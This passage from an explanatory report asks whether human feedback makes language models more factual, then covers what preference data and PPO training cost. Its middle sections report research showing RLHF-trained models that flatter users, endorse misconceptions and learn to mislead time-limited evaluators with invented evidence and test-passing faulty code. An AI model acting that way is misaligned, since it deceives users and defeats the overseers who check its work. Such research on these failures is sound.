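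In *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, a pseudonymous blogger, kalomaze, describes a small experiment that also used no human ratings. The scorer learned from constructed pairs of answers to prefer doubt when a question was about an invented researcher and a confident answer when it was about a famous one. About 300 steps of reinforcement learning made Qwen3-8B much less likely to accept that the invented people existed. In earlier attempts, with an unbalanced mix of questions and no upper limit on the reward, the model had begun to deny knowing real people as well. Goldberg had warned of the same risk in 2023 and suggested high scores for right answers, fairly low ones for abstaining and strongly negative ones for errors, but added that this "is not easy to get right".

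## Does feedback from human raters make models more factual in practice?

The first evidence from a general-purpose assistant came with InstructGPT in 2022, and people still cite it on both sides of this question. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on two tests of truthfulness. On one of them, however, models trained only with supervised fine-tuning did better than models that also went through reinforcement learning.

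### InstructGPT's two tests

The first test used "closed-domain" tasks, typically summarizing an article, in which the answer should contain only information from a text in the prompt. Raters read answers to customers' prompts and marked 41% of GPT-3's and 21% of InstructGPT's as containing made-up content. This measures hallucination, not factuality. Because raters only have to compare two texts, their ratings are probably fairly reliable, but they give little indication of how the model handles a question about history.

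The second test was TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 short questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. Some were chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative, so the most useful figure is the share of answers that are both truthful and informative.

The paper gives two accounts of how much InstructGPT gained here. The introduction to the preprint puts the rate of truthful and informative answers at "about twice" GPT-3's. The results section, which relies on human graders, calls the improvements "small but significant". In the conference version, Ouyang and colleagues dropped the "twice" and kept the "small but significant". The likely reason is in the acknowledgements, which thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains of the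 PPO models. Those automatic scores, which come from language models trained to grade answers, are in the appendix:

| 175-billion-parameter model | True | True and informative | True, if told to decline when unsure | True and informative, if told to decline when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28% | 25% | 44% | 24% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 52% | 27% | 85% | 21% |
| PPO without GPT-3's original training text | 76% | 75% | 94% | 59% |
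| InstructGPT | 71% | 69% | 61% | 32% |

InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 ranges from 8 to 44 points depending on the prompt, even with the same automatic grader. The supervised model scored 85% mostly by declining to answer, and only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. InstructGPT also scored lower than the version trained without GPT-3's original training text, which OpenAI had mixed back in to protect other abilities. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that doing so can bring back undesirable behavior found in that text.

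The one exception to the gains was the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, which human graders scored slightly below a GPT-3 model of the same size. On the TruthfulQA questions that had not been selected against GPT-3, the improvement was a couple of percentage points smaller but still significant.

### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

The post that announced the models in January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, gives figures for GPT-3, the supervised models and InstructGPT, averaged over three sizes:

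| | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up content when the prompt supplies a text | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

The paper puts InstructGPT's rate of made-up content at 21%, and neither document explains the difference. On the closed-domain tasks, supervised fine-tuning removed most of the made-up content, but reinforcement learning brought some of it back. On TruthfulQA, all of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

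A commenter on Goldberg's essay cited the result in the first row as evidence against the claim that supervised training teaches models to make things up. Another commenter replied that the chart was misleading because it pooled the three model sizes. They said the supervised model made things up less than InstructGPT only at 175 billion parameters, and only slightly, while InstructGPT was better at following instructions and constraints.

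The reply is hard to reconcile with the pooled figures. A small gap at one size could produce a gap of more than 9 points overall only if the mix of sizes differed between the two methods. The paper shows the results by size only as a chart, so the dispute is hard to settle exactly. But both commenters accept that the supervised model made up less at 175 billion parameters, the size most people would care about. The fall from 41% to 21% is therefore poor evidence that reinforcement learning makes models more factual.

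It isn't good evidence against Schulman's argument either, which was about questions a model answers from its own knowledge. TruthfulQA is closer to that case, and reinforcement learning did help there, although the automatic scores overstate how much.

Longer answers may explain some of the extra made-up content, because raters judge each answer as a whole and a longer answer has more chances to fail. If each sentence has a 5% chance of containing an invented detail, a one-sentence answer fails 5% of the time and a five-sentence answer 23% of the time. The contractors' example answers were short, averaging 38 tokens on their own prompts and 88 on customers' prompts, and a model that imitates them will tend to be brief too. Ouyang and colleagues don't report the answer lengths needed to test this explanation.

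Another possible reason is that OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness when producing the training data. The reward model therefore learned from people instructed to prefer a flawed but helpful answer to an accurate but less helpful one. The instructions for the final evaluation put truthfulness first, but outside high-stakes subjects, raters could still favour a much more helpful answer that was slightly less truthful.

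Some of InstructGPT's mistakes seem to result from human raters' feedback. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it wrote that some experts believe a sock helps the brain leave its meditative state, then added that no hard evidence supported these theories. It had learned cautious wording but not when to use it. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that nobody could predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the hedging arose because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. They attribute the invented experts to a shortage of training prompts with false premises.

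### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 with its base version. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of professional and school exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining. Post-training made a larger difference on TruthfulQA, where the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, the previous generation, but the post-trained model was far better.

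These results are compatible if RLHF mostly changes which of its stored answers a model gives. The web text used to train a base model contains both the myth about coughing and the correction, and rewarding the correction makes the model more likely to give it. RLHF helps less with an exam question about an obscure statute, because feedback on style and helpfulness doesn't supply a fact the model lacks. OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT similarly described the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had.

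Calibration became worse. OpenAI measured it on part of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, using the expected calibration error. To calculate this, one sorts the answers into groups by the model's confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|,$$

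where $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $n$ is the total. The base model's error was 0.007, so its confidence was off by less than one percentage point on average. After post-training the error was 0.074, or more than seven points.

The formula for the optimal RLHF policy shows how a model can lose calibration while its multiple-choice test scores stay the same. Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and on questions like this A is right 70% of the time. If the reward model scores A higher by 1.0 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the odds of A rise by a factor of 7.4, and its probability becomes 95%. A is still the first choice, so the test score doesn't change, but the model now gives a 95% probability to an answer that is right 70% of the time.

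*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) traces the same loss of calibration to preference training in general, including DPO, and calls it "a universal issue". The loss matters because a model's confidence is one of the few warnings users have that an answer may be wrong. However, the models retain some information about how likely they are to be right. When researchers asked 2023 chatbots to state their confidence, the stated figures were usually better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers.

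OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its latest GPT-3.5 model on internal factuality tests designed to be difficult. The two have different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Some of the feedback also targeted factual errors specifically. To reduce false statements about the world, OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual and gathered extra comparisons for the reward model. To reduce made-up content in closed-domain tasks, it had GPT-4 find the hallucinations in its own answers and rewrite them, then used the before-and-after pairs as preference data. The report gives no other details of the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement on TruthfulQA came from ordinary ratings and how much from the feedback aimed at errors.

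### Public preference data

Researchers outside OpenAI can see the effect of each training stage more clearly in open models, because they can measure the model after every stage. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) did this in *More RLHF, More Trust?* with Llama 7B and three Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They used about 100,000 examples from a public Anthropic data set in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses, then trained it further with either PPO or DPO.

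Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% relative to the base models. Most of the fall came from supervised fine-tuning, and neither PPO nor DPO made up for it. The same training made the models better at recognizing immoral actions, a task closer to what the raters had been judging. The share of immoral actions they failed to recognize dropped from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO.

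The result is only limited evidence about larger models. Small models of that generation often did little better than guessing on TruthfulQA, so a relative fall of a quarter may amount to only a few percentage points. The supervised stage also trained the model to imitate responses written by a language model, a form of distillation. Still, the study shows that a group using a standard public data set and the standard recipe shouldn't expect truthfulness to improve as a by-product.

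Li and colleagues also asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 statements expressing stereotypes. The models' agreement rate rose from under 40% to over 80%, again mostly at the supervised stage. The researchers suggest that helpfulness data teaches a model to agree with whatever the user asserts. This tendency, known as sycophancy, can make a model less accurate when the user is wrong.

### What raters reward

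Fact-checking a paragraph can take much longer than reading it. An InstructGPT contractor ranked up to nine answers, each of which might have contained a dozen claims. OpenAI generally told contractors to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for, but people don't always know when they lack it. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the literature as finding that human feedback often rewards "plausibility over verifiability". Experiments have identified several features that make false answers plausible.

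Confidence can influence human ratings. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) collected overall quality scores for model answers, along with separate judgements of ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing to answer. It then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals had the largest effect, and factual errors counted for less than their importance would suggest. This hurts accuracy because it penalizes a model more for declining to answer than for answering wrongly. In the notation used earlier for the value of abstaining, "I don't know" gets a negative score.

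They next instructed models to write in a more or less assertive style and compared the crowd workers' error reports with their own careful checks. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and more of them when the writing was assertive. Asking people directly about factual errors is therefore not enough if they have to rely on their impression of the text. Reward models can pick up the same bias. Some trained on ordinary preference data have given a wrong answer a higher score when it included a statement of high confidence.

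Length has a similar effect, as Stiennon and colleagues showed for summaries. Raters have reason to prefer longer answers, which are often more useful, but each extra sentence adds a claim that they probably won't check.

Researchers have paid the most attention to models' tendency to agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by as much as 27 percentage points. When a user merely questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time.

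"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data to find out whether human preferences were responsible for models' tendency to agree with users. A language model labelled the responses for 23 features, such as being truthful, well written or in line with the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, raising the chance that a rater chose a response by up to about 6 percentage points, all else equal. Raters also favoured truthful responses, and the two preferences conflict only when the user is mistaken.

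Sharma and colleagues then created that conflict with 266 common misconceptions. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored a well-written response endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with a good explanation did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the preference model still scored the false response higher almost half the time, and human raters preferred it more than a third of the time. A rater who shares a misconception has no reason to mark it down, so the raters' own knowledge limits how much their feedback can improve a model's accuracy.

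A newer study found that people also prefer agreement from far more capable models. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the sycophantic responses as better and placed more trust in the model that gave them. The study directly measured what people reward, but it is only indirect evidence about accuracy because the questions concerned personal conflicts, which often have no factually correct answer.

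In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it so flattering that OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because it did well in standard tests and in a trial with users, who were judging the same quality that the new reward had encouraged.

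### Training against a rater who can be fooled

Errors that raters miss matter more in reinforcement learning than in a survey because training makes answers that score well more common, including false but persuasive ones.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes models more accurate in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on questions about long passages from the QuALITY benchmark and on programming problems from APPS, both of which have known right answers. Human evaluators had three to ten minutes per item to judge whether outputs from before and after RLHF were correct. RLHF made the models better at convincing the evaluators but not at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programs. The models learned to support wrong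 answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try.

We can estimate how such a change affects incentives with the threshold formula from the discussion of abstention, where $d$ is the probability that a rater catches a false answer and $c$ is the penalty for a caught one. Suppose $c$ is 3 and raters initially catch 60% of false answers. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model's chance of being right is above 58%. If training lowers the catch rate by 24 points, to 36%, the threshold drops to 31%. The policy has increased the expected reward for guessing by becoming harder to check, and it would appear to be improving if the same people rated it again under the same time limit.

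The time limit is also the main reason for caution about the result, since evaluators with an hour per passage would have caught more errors. But a few minutes per item is realistic for commercial rating. The models were small, at about 7 billion parameters, though a more capable model should be better at writing a convincing wrong answer.

### Asking raters to find the errors

An overall preference doesn't show why a rater chose one answer over another. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) collected more specific feedback on paragraph-long answers that a model wrote using supplied Wikipedia passages. Annotators highlighted the parts of each answer that were irrelevant or repetitive and the parts that were wrong or unsupported by the passages, and they noted what was missing.

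The team trained a separate reward model for each category. The one for factual errors scored each sentence as the policy finished it, so the penalty applied to the incorrect sentence rather than the whole answer. The training set had 3,853 questions, about a ninth as many prompts as InstructGPT's reward model was trained on. In human evaluation, the resulting policy made fewer factual errors than one trained on ordinary preferences. By changing the weights on the three rewards, the team could also adjust the balance between completeness and brevity, which is implicit in an overall preference score.

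Human feedback has helped most with models that answer questions about images, which often describe objects that aren't there. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) collected 10,000 comparisons in which people saw two descriptions of an image and identified the one with more hallucinations. They also gave the reward model facts that the policy didn't see, such as human-written captions, so that it could check a description instead of judging how convincing it sounded. Their model scored 60% higher than other systems on a new benchmark of 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations. Part of that gain came from improvements the team also made to the supervised training data.

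Training on corrected answers can require fewer labelled examples than training on ordinary comparisons. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had annotators rewrite only the hallucinated segments of an image description, so that each preferred answer differed from the rejected one mainly in its errors. With 1,400 examples, they cut their base model's hallucination rate by 34.8% and did better than Sun and colleagues' model had with 10,000. Correction removes most of the other differences found in an ordinary comparison, where the preferred answer may also be longer, friendlier and better organized. A reward model needs many such comparisons to learn which difference mattered.

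Human feedback has therefore improved accuracy most reliably when raters looked for errors and had something to check the answers against. Wu and colleagues' annotators had the passages, the image raters had the picture, and Stiennon and colleagues' raters had the Reddit post. Training on general preferences can still reduce popular misconceptions, as the TruthfulQA results for InstructGPT and GPT-4 suggest, but it also rewards confidence, length and agreement. There is least evidence on questions that a model answers from memory, where raters would have to look up each claim themselves. OpenAI's use of flagged ChatGPT answers is the main example of human feedback aimed at such errors, but the company didn't publish a test of its effect.

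## What does human preference data cost?

Developers usually buy human preference data from companies that recruit and manage raters. Published prices for comparing two answers run from under a dollar to $20. Feedback on factual errors probably costs close to the top of that range, because looking up a claim takes longer than deciding which answer reads better.

### One purchase from start to finish

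*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes what happens when a team buys comparisons from a vendor, using the example of a fairly small contract worth about $500,000. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert mentions that his own team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data sets, commissioned human data in the same way as the large labs.

The buyer first has to find a vendor willing to take the work. Vendors can organize only so many raters at once, and they favour customers with large budgets or well-known names, so a new group may struggle to get data quickly. For mathematics and programming, the buyer has to book raters weeks ahead. Large labs also worry about who else can see their orders. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that several labs mostly stopped buying from Scale AI after its deal with Meta,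 because they didn't want Meta to see the data they valued most.

Standard contracts often forbid the buyer to release the data, sometimes in the fine print, so a group that plans to publish has to negotiate this before signing. Lambert also reports that vendors repeatedly failed to deliver what they had promised until customers threatened legal or financial action.

The two sides then agree on instructions for the raters. These long documents cover priorities and awkward cases, and outsiders almost never see them. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy and hosts it on his book's website. A buyer who cares about accuracy has to decide, for example, whether raters must look up claims and what they should do when they can't find an answer.

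The data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks. The raters compare answers from the buyer's own model, so the buyer has to keep that model running for them and have its training code ready before the first batch. The buyer throws away a larger share of the early batches, which show where the raters have misunderstood the instructions. By the fourth or fifth week, the buyer hopes to see the data improving the model. A first-time buyer may see no improvement by then and still have to keep collecting comparisons of answers from a model it has little confidence in.

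Lambert's newsletter gives a price of $5 to $20 per comparison, so $500,000 buys 25,000 to 100,000 comparisons. If a team discards the first two of six equal batches, each comparison it keeps effectively costs 50% more, or $7.50 to $30. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data they never used in a final model, and he treats this as a normal cost of business.

Some vendors deliver much less than the buyer paid for. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes an order worth 5 million yuan (about $740,000) that passed through several layers of subcontractors, until the price per item fell to 1.5–3 yuan (22–44 cents). Someone labelled the first 5% carefully and padded out the other 95%. Large Chinese buyers now train models with and without each vendor's data to see whether it helps, and blacklist vendors whose data doesn't.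 Each test requires a training run, which is harder for a small group to afford.

### Why buying once is not enough

Preference data goes stale because training changes the policy, the model whose answers the raters judged. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2024) describes how this happens. The reward model usually learns from answers the policy generated before reinforcement learning began. As training continues, it has to score answers that are less and less like the ones it learned from. The team can collect new comparisons and train a new reward model, but that takes time, and any human raters have to be paid again.

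Suppose the first 50,000 comparisons come from a model that often rambles. The raters mostly choose the more concise answer, the reward model learns this preference, and the policy soon stops rambling. Its new answers are all fairly concise and differ in other ways, such as whether the studies they cite exist. Few of the old comparisons involved those differences, so the reward model has little basis for telling good answers from bad ones.

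Meta collected about 1.4 million preference comparisons for Llama 2, its 2023 family of open-weight models, in 14 stages. The average stage had about 100,000 comparisons, which would have cost between $500,000 and $2 million at Lambert's prices.

It is less clear how recent the data has to be. Lambert counts preference data as on-policy if the answers come from the current family of models, even if not from the latest version. He concedes that the need for such data "is not well documented". Part of the evidence is indirect. The developers of Llama 2 and the early Claude models reported that several rounds of RLHF helped. He also cites research that found on-policy data particularly important compared with popular public data sets, which pool answers from many models.

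Kang and colleagues' experiment with biographies gives more direct evidence on factual accuracy. A reward model built on Llama 2's own answers worked better than one built on GPT-3.5's. An automatic checker labelled the answers, but human raters judging another model's answers would face the same problem.

People write the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and a team can use them on any base model. A group that inherits a good set can therefore keep using it, but needs to replace its preference data as the model improves.

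### The price of one comparison

At the start of 2025, in Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025*, Lambert estimated that a human preference judgement cost $5 to $20 and a language model's less than a cent. Lee and colleagues had earlier estimated 67 cents for a human judgement. They based this on Google Cloud's list price for classifying text, which was $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words, or about 11 cents a unit. A Reddit post and two candidate summaries averaged 304 words, or about six units.

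| Price per comparison | 50,000 comparisons | 1.4 million comparisons (Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.67 | $33,500 | $938,000 |
| $5 | $250,000 | $7 million |
| $20 | $1 million | $28 million |

Some of the gap comes from the length of the text. A 200-word conversation followed by two 400-word answers would cost $2.20 at Google's rate, more than three times as much as the Reddit task.

The raters' skill can affect cost more than length does. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise that rate for attorneys. If a lawyer takes ten minutes to compare two answers to a legal question, the pay alone is $67, a hundred times Lee and colleagues' estimate.

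Overheads add to the cost. Lee and colleagues say that their figure leaves out the cost of training the raters and the difference between experts and crowd workers. A vendor also has to recruit and supervise people and make a profit. Mercor, a US company that hires professionals to write and grade training tasks, pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to a report by The Information relayed in 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. At that ratio, the lawyer's comparison would cost the buyer $100.

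Lee and colleagues calculated their published price by multiplying a list price by a word count, and Lambert published a range without a breakdown. Neither is an invoiced price, and the two are for different purchases. Lambert's is the better guide for someone training a general assistant.

Even his range may not pay for much fact-checking. If two answers each contain a dozen claims and a rater spends one minute looking up each claim, checking both takes 24 minutes. At $30 an hour, that costs $12 in wages, or $18 with a vendor's share included. Checking 50,000 comparisons would cost $900,000. Feedback aimed at errors may need fewer examples. Wu and colleagues improved factual accuracy with 3,853 annotated questions, and Yu and colleagues cut hallucinations in image descriptions with 1,400 corrections. At $18 each, those would cost about $69,000 and $25,000. A group that mainly wants accuracy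 can therefore spend much less than one that wants to improve everything at once, provided its raters have a source to check claims against.

Lambert's estimate for Llama 2 provides a check on his range. He guessed that Meta spent about $10 million to $20 million on all of the model's post-training, including supervised fine-tuning and safety work as well as the 1.4 million comparisons. At $20 each, the comparisons alone would have cost $28 million. If Meta had spent all the money on comparisons, each would have cost between $7 and $14. Some of it went on other things, so the average price was probably lower, close to the bottom of Lambert's range, which is plausible for such a large order. The agreement isn't strong confirmation, though, because both figures are Lambert's and he may have derived one from the other.

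### Do developers spend more on people than on computing?

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, argue that human data now costs more than computing. They added up estimates of the 2024 revenue of the main labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. They compared this with the total published computing cost of training six leading models from that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. The revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost.

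The two totals cover very different things. The revenue is everything the labelling companies earned in a year from all their customers, which includes payment for preference data but also for example answers, prompts, test questions and work on models that were never released. The computing cost covers only the final training runs of six models. Zhu and Kang state in footnotes that it excludes data centre construction and the research done before each run. That research includes many experiments and smaller trials, and developers also train models that weren't among the six.

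The revenue estimates are also uncertain, but they may err in the other direction. Zhu and Kang quote Bloomberg's estimate that Scale AI's 2024 revenue was about $870 million, while Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion. 虎嗅网 cites a Forbes report that Surge AI took in about $1.2 billion that year. Vendors' revenue also excludes the pay of raters whom the labs employ directly, as xAI has done from the start.

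Company accounts from 2026 indicate how much the missing computing could matter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first half of the year. Mercor earned $614 million from all its customers in the same six months, so Anthropic's computing bill was about 15 times the revenue of one of the biggest vendors. That bill probably includes running models for customers, which isn't training, and Anthropic buys from other vendors too. Even so, the labs seem unlikely to be spending more on human data than on computing overall. Zhu and Kang's ratio is better read as showing only that human data can cost more than the final training run.

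Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. The 88-fold figure can't be the growth in total spending. If the labelling companies earned $2 billion in 2024, it would put their combined 2023 revenue at about $23 million, not much more than Lambert thinks Meta spent on post-training Llama 2 alone. Zhu and Kang say that Mercor drove most of the growth, and that its annual revenue reportedly rose from $1 million to $100 million. That hundredfold rise adds only $99 million to the total.

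Zhu and Kang's two case studies are closer to the position of a small group. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, cost $360 in computing for its final training run and used 600 examples, which they value at $60,000. MiniMax-M1, a much larger reasoning model, cost about $500,000 in computing for its reinforcement learning and used about 140,000 examples, which they value at $14 million. Both valuations assume that each example would cost $100 if a person produced it, and neither is an amount that anyone paid. Zhu and Kang point out that even at $10 per example, the data would cost 17 times as much as the computing in the first case and about 3 times as much in the second. Teams on small budgets therefore have a strong reason to look for examples that people didn't have to write.

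### From comparisons to expert tasks

The large labs now spend heavily on a different kind of human data. Experts write tasks, solutions and marking schemes, and software engineers build training environments, simulated workplaces where a model attempts those tasks and receives a score. Kourabi and Patel say that contracts with experts usually last at least three months. They put the price of a working copy of a website at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies.

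A hundred such copies cost $2 million, which would buy 100,000 to 400,000 comparisons at Lambert's prices. But the buyer can reuse the copies to train later models without paying again. Comparisons of an old model's answers hold their value less well, which may partly explain why spending has shifted.

Mercor's growth gives some idea of the scale. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Mercor's annualized revenue reached $2 billion in June 2026, up from $1 billion in 2025. Annualized revenue projects a recent rate over a full year, so it is much higher than the $614 million Mercor earned in the first half. About 91% of that $614 million came from companies that develop foundation models. Deeptune, which Mercor bought in July, builds environments that copy programs such as Excel and Slack for models to practise in.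 *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced in November that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, partly to build more environments, and that its network had more than five million experts.

EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American labelling firms. Within China, 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a real user's behaviour and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a record of a complete piece of work.

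None of these figures separates preference data from the rest, so they don't show whether labs now spend less on comparisons than in 2023. They are also weak evidence about accuracy. An expert can notice a false statement that an ordinary rater would miss, but much of the new work trains models to operate software and complete office tasks, not to answer questions from memory.

### Free preference data

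A group that can't afford a contract can download existing comparisons for free. The best-known sets are Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, the volunteer-made OpenAssistant data, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. All four are licensed for commercial use.

| Data set | Size | Raters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful and harmless (2022) | About 161,000 training comparisons | Paid crowd workers in the United States | MIT |
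| OpenAssistant Conversations (2023) | About 161,000 messages with 461,000 quality ratings | More than 13,000 volunteers | Apache 2.0 |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | About 10,000 pairs of answers | Paid raters in the United States, at least three per answer | CC BY 4.0 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | More than 40,000 comparisons | Paid raters in many countries, including specialists in science and programming | CC BY 4.0 |

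These datasets would be expensive to replace. At Lambert's prices, a new dataset the size of Anthropic's would cost between $800,000 and $3.2 million, and one the size of HelpSteer3-Preference would cost between $200,000 and $800,000. Yet HelpSteer3-Preference has only about 3% as many comparisons as Meta collected for Llama 2.

Anthropic's raters compared answers from the company's own early, unreleased models, which were far weaker than today's. For the helpful half of the data, raters were supposed to choose the more helpful and honest answer, but they made one choice covering both qualities, so nobody can tell how often honesty decided it. Li and colleagues used this data set when they found that truthfulness fell after the standard training recipe.

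OpenAssistant is limited in a different way, because volunteers wrote the assistant's replies as well as the questions. Other volunteers then ranked the replies. The dataset is a useful source of example answers in many languages, but it is less suitable as preference data because it compares human-written replies, which don't cover the mistakes that a language model tends to make.

HelpSteer2 is the most useful of the four for accuracy because its raters scored each answer separately for correctness, from 0 to 4, as well as for helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A team can use these scores to train a reward model that gives correctness more weight than an overall preference would. HelpSteer2 is small, however. HelpSteer3-Preference is larger and has harder prompts, but it records which answer the raters preferred overall instead of a separate correctness score.

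All four are stale for a new group, since none contains answers from the model that group is training. The group can reuse the prompts, have its own model answer them and collect new judgements, but it has to pay for those judgements.

Free data from other sources can be worse. Lee and colleagues also tried the Stanford Human Preferences data set, which treats votes on Reddit comments as preferences. After they corrected for answer length, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve on supervised fine-tuning, whether the labels came from people or from a language model.

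Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, but in the lecture he says that "very few" do. The второй wording seems more accurate, since he names NVIDIA's HelpSteer work as the leading example in both places. He adds that many new teams skip human data and use judgements from language models or a reward model trained by someone else. Teams that do buy human data have few public examples of instructions, rejected batches or quality checks to learn from, and have to work out most of the process during a six-week contract.

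## What computing does the training need?

RLHF with PPO needs more hardware than supervised fine-tuning for two reasons. It keeps four models in memory instead of one, which determines how many accelerators (the chips that train language models, usually GPUs) a group must have at once. The policy also has to generate new answers throughout training, which largely determines how long the group needs the accelerators.

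### Four models in memory

PPO uses four models, which are the policy, the value model, the reward model and a reference model. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. Lambert describes the value model as an additional copy of the language model that predicts a value for every token. Training updates only the policy and the value model.

A model takes up far more memory during training than in use. For each parameter, a typical setup stores a 16-bit value for calculating (2 bytes), a gradient (2 bytes), a more precise 32-bit copy (4 bytes) and two running averages of past gradients (8 bytes), or 16 bytes in all. A frozen parameter needs only the first 2 bytes. If all four models have $N$ parameters, they need

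$$16N + 16N + 2N + 2N = 36N \text{ bytes}.$$

The table converts this into Nvidia H100s, which have 80 GB of memory each, and assumes a round rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. Actual prices vary with the supplier and contract.

| | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 112 GB | 1,120 GB |
| Value model | 112 GB | 1,120 GB |
| Reward model | 14 GB | 140 GB |
| Reference model | 14 GB | 140 GB |
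| Total | 252 GB | 2,520 GB |
| H100s needed to hold it | 4 | 32 |
| Rent per day | $288 | $2,304 |

Supervised fine-tuning needs only the memory in the first row, which takes two H100s for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. Nvidia's newer B200 has about 180 GB of memory, so two would hold the four smaller models and 14 would hold the four larger ones. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) uses 18 bytes per trained parameter instead of 16, which gives a total of 280 GB for the four smaller models.

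These totals are minimums. Training also stores activations, the intermediate results needed to calculate gradients, which take up more memory as answers get longer. Most modern setups also keep another copy of the policy in a program built for fast text generation, which adds 14 GB or 140 GB, plus a cache for every answer in progress.

A group can use fewer GPUs if it moves some of the data to the computer's ordinary memory. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an open training framework that can run PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with four RTX 4090s, gaming cards with 24 GB each. Moving the 32-bit copies and the running averages off the GPUs reduces the 252 GB to 84 GB. This slows training because the data has to travel back and forth.

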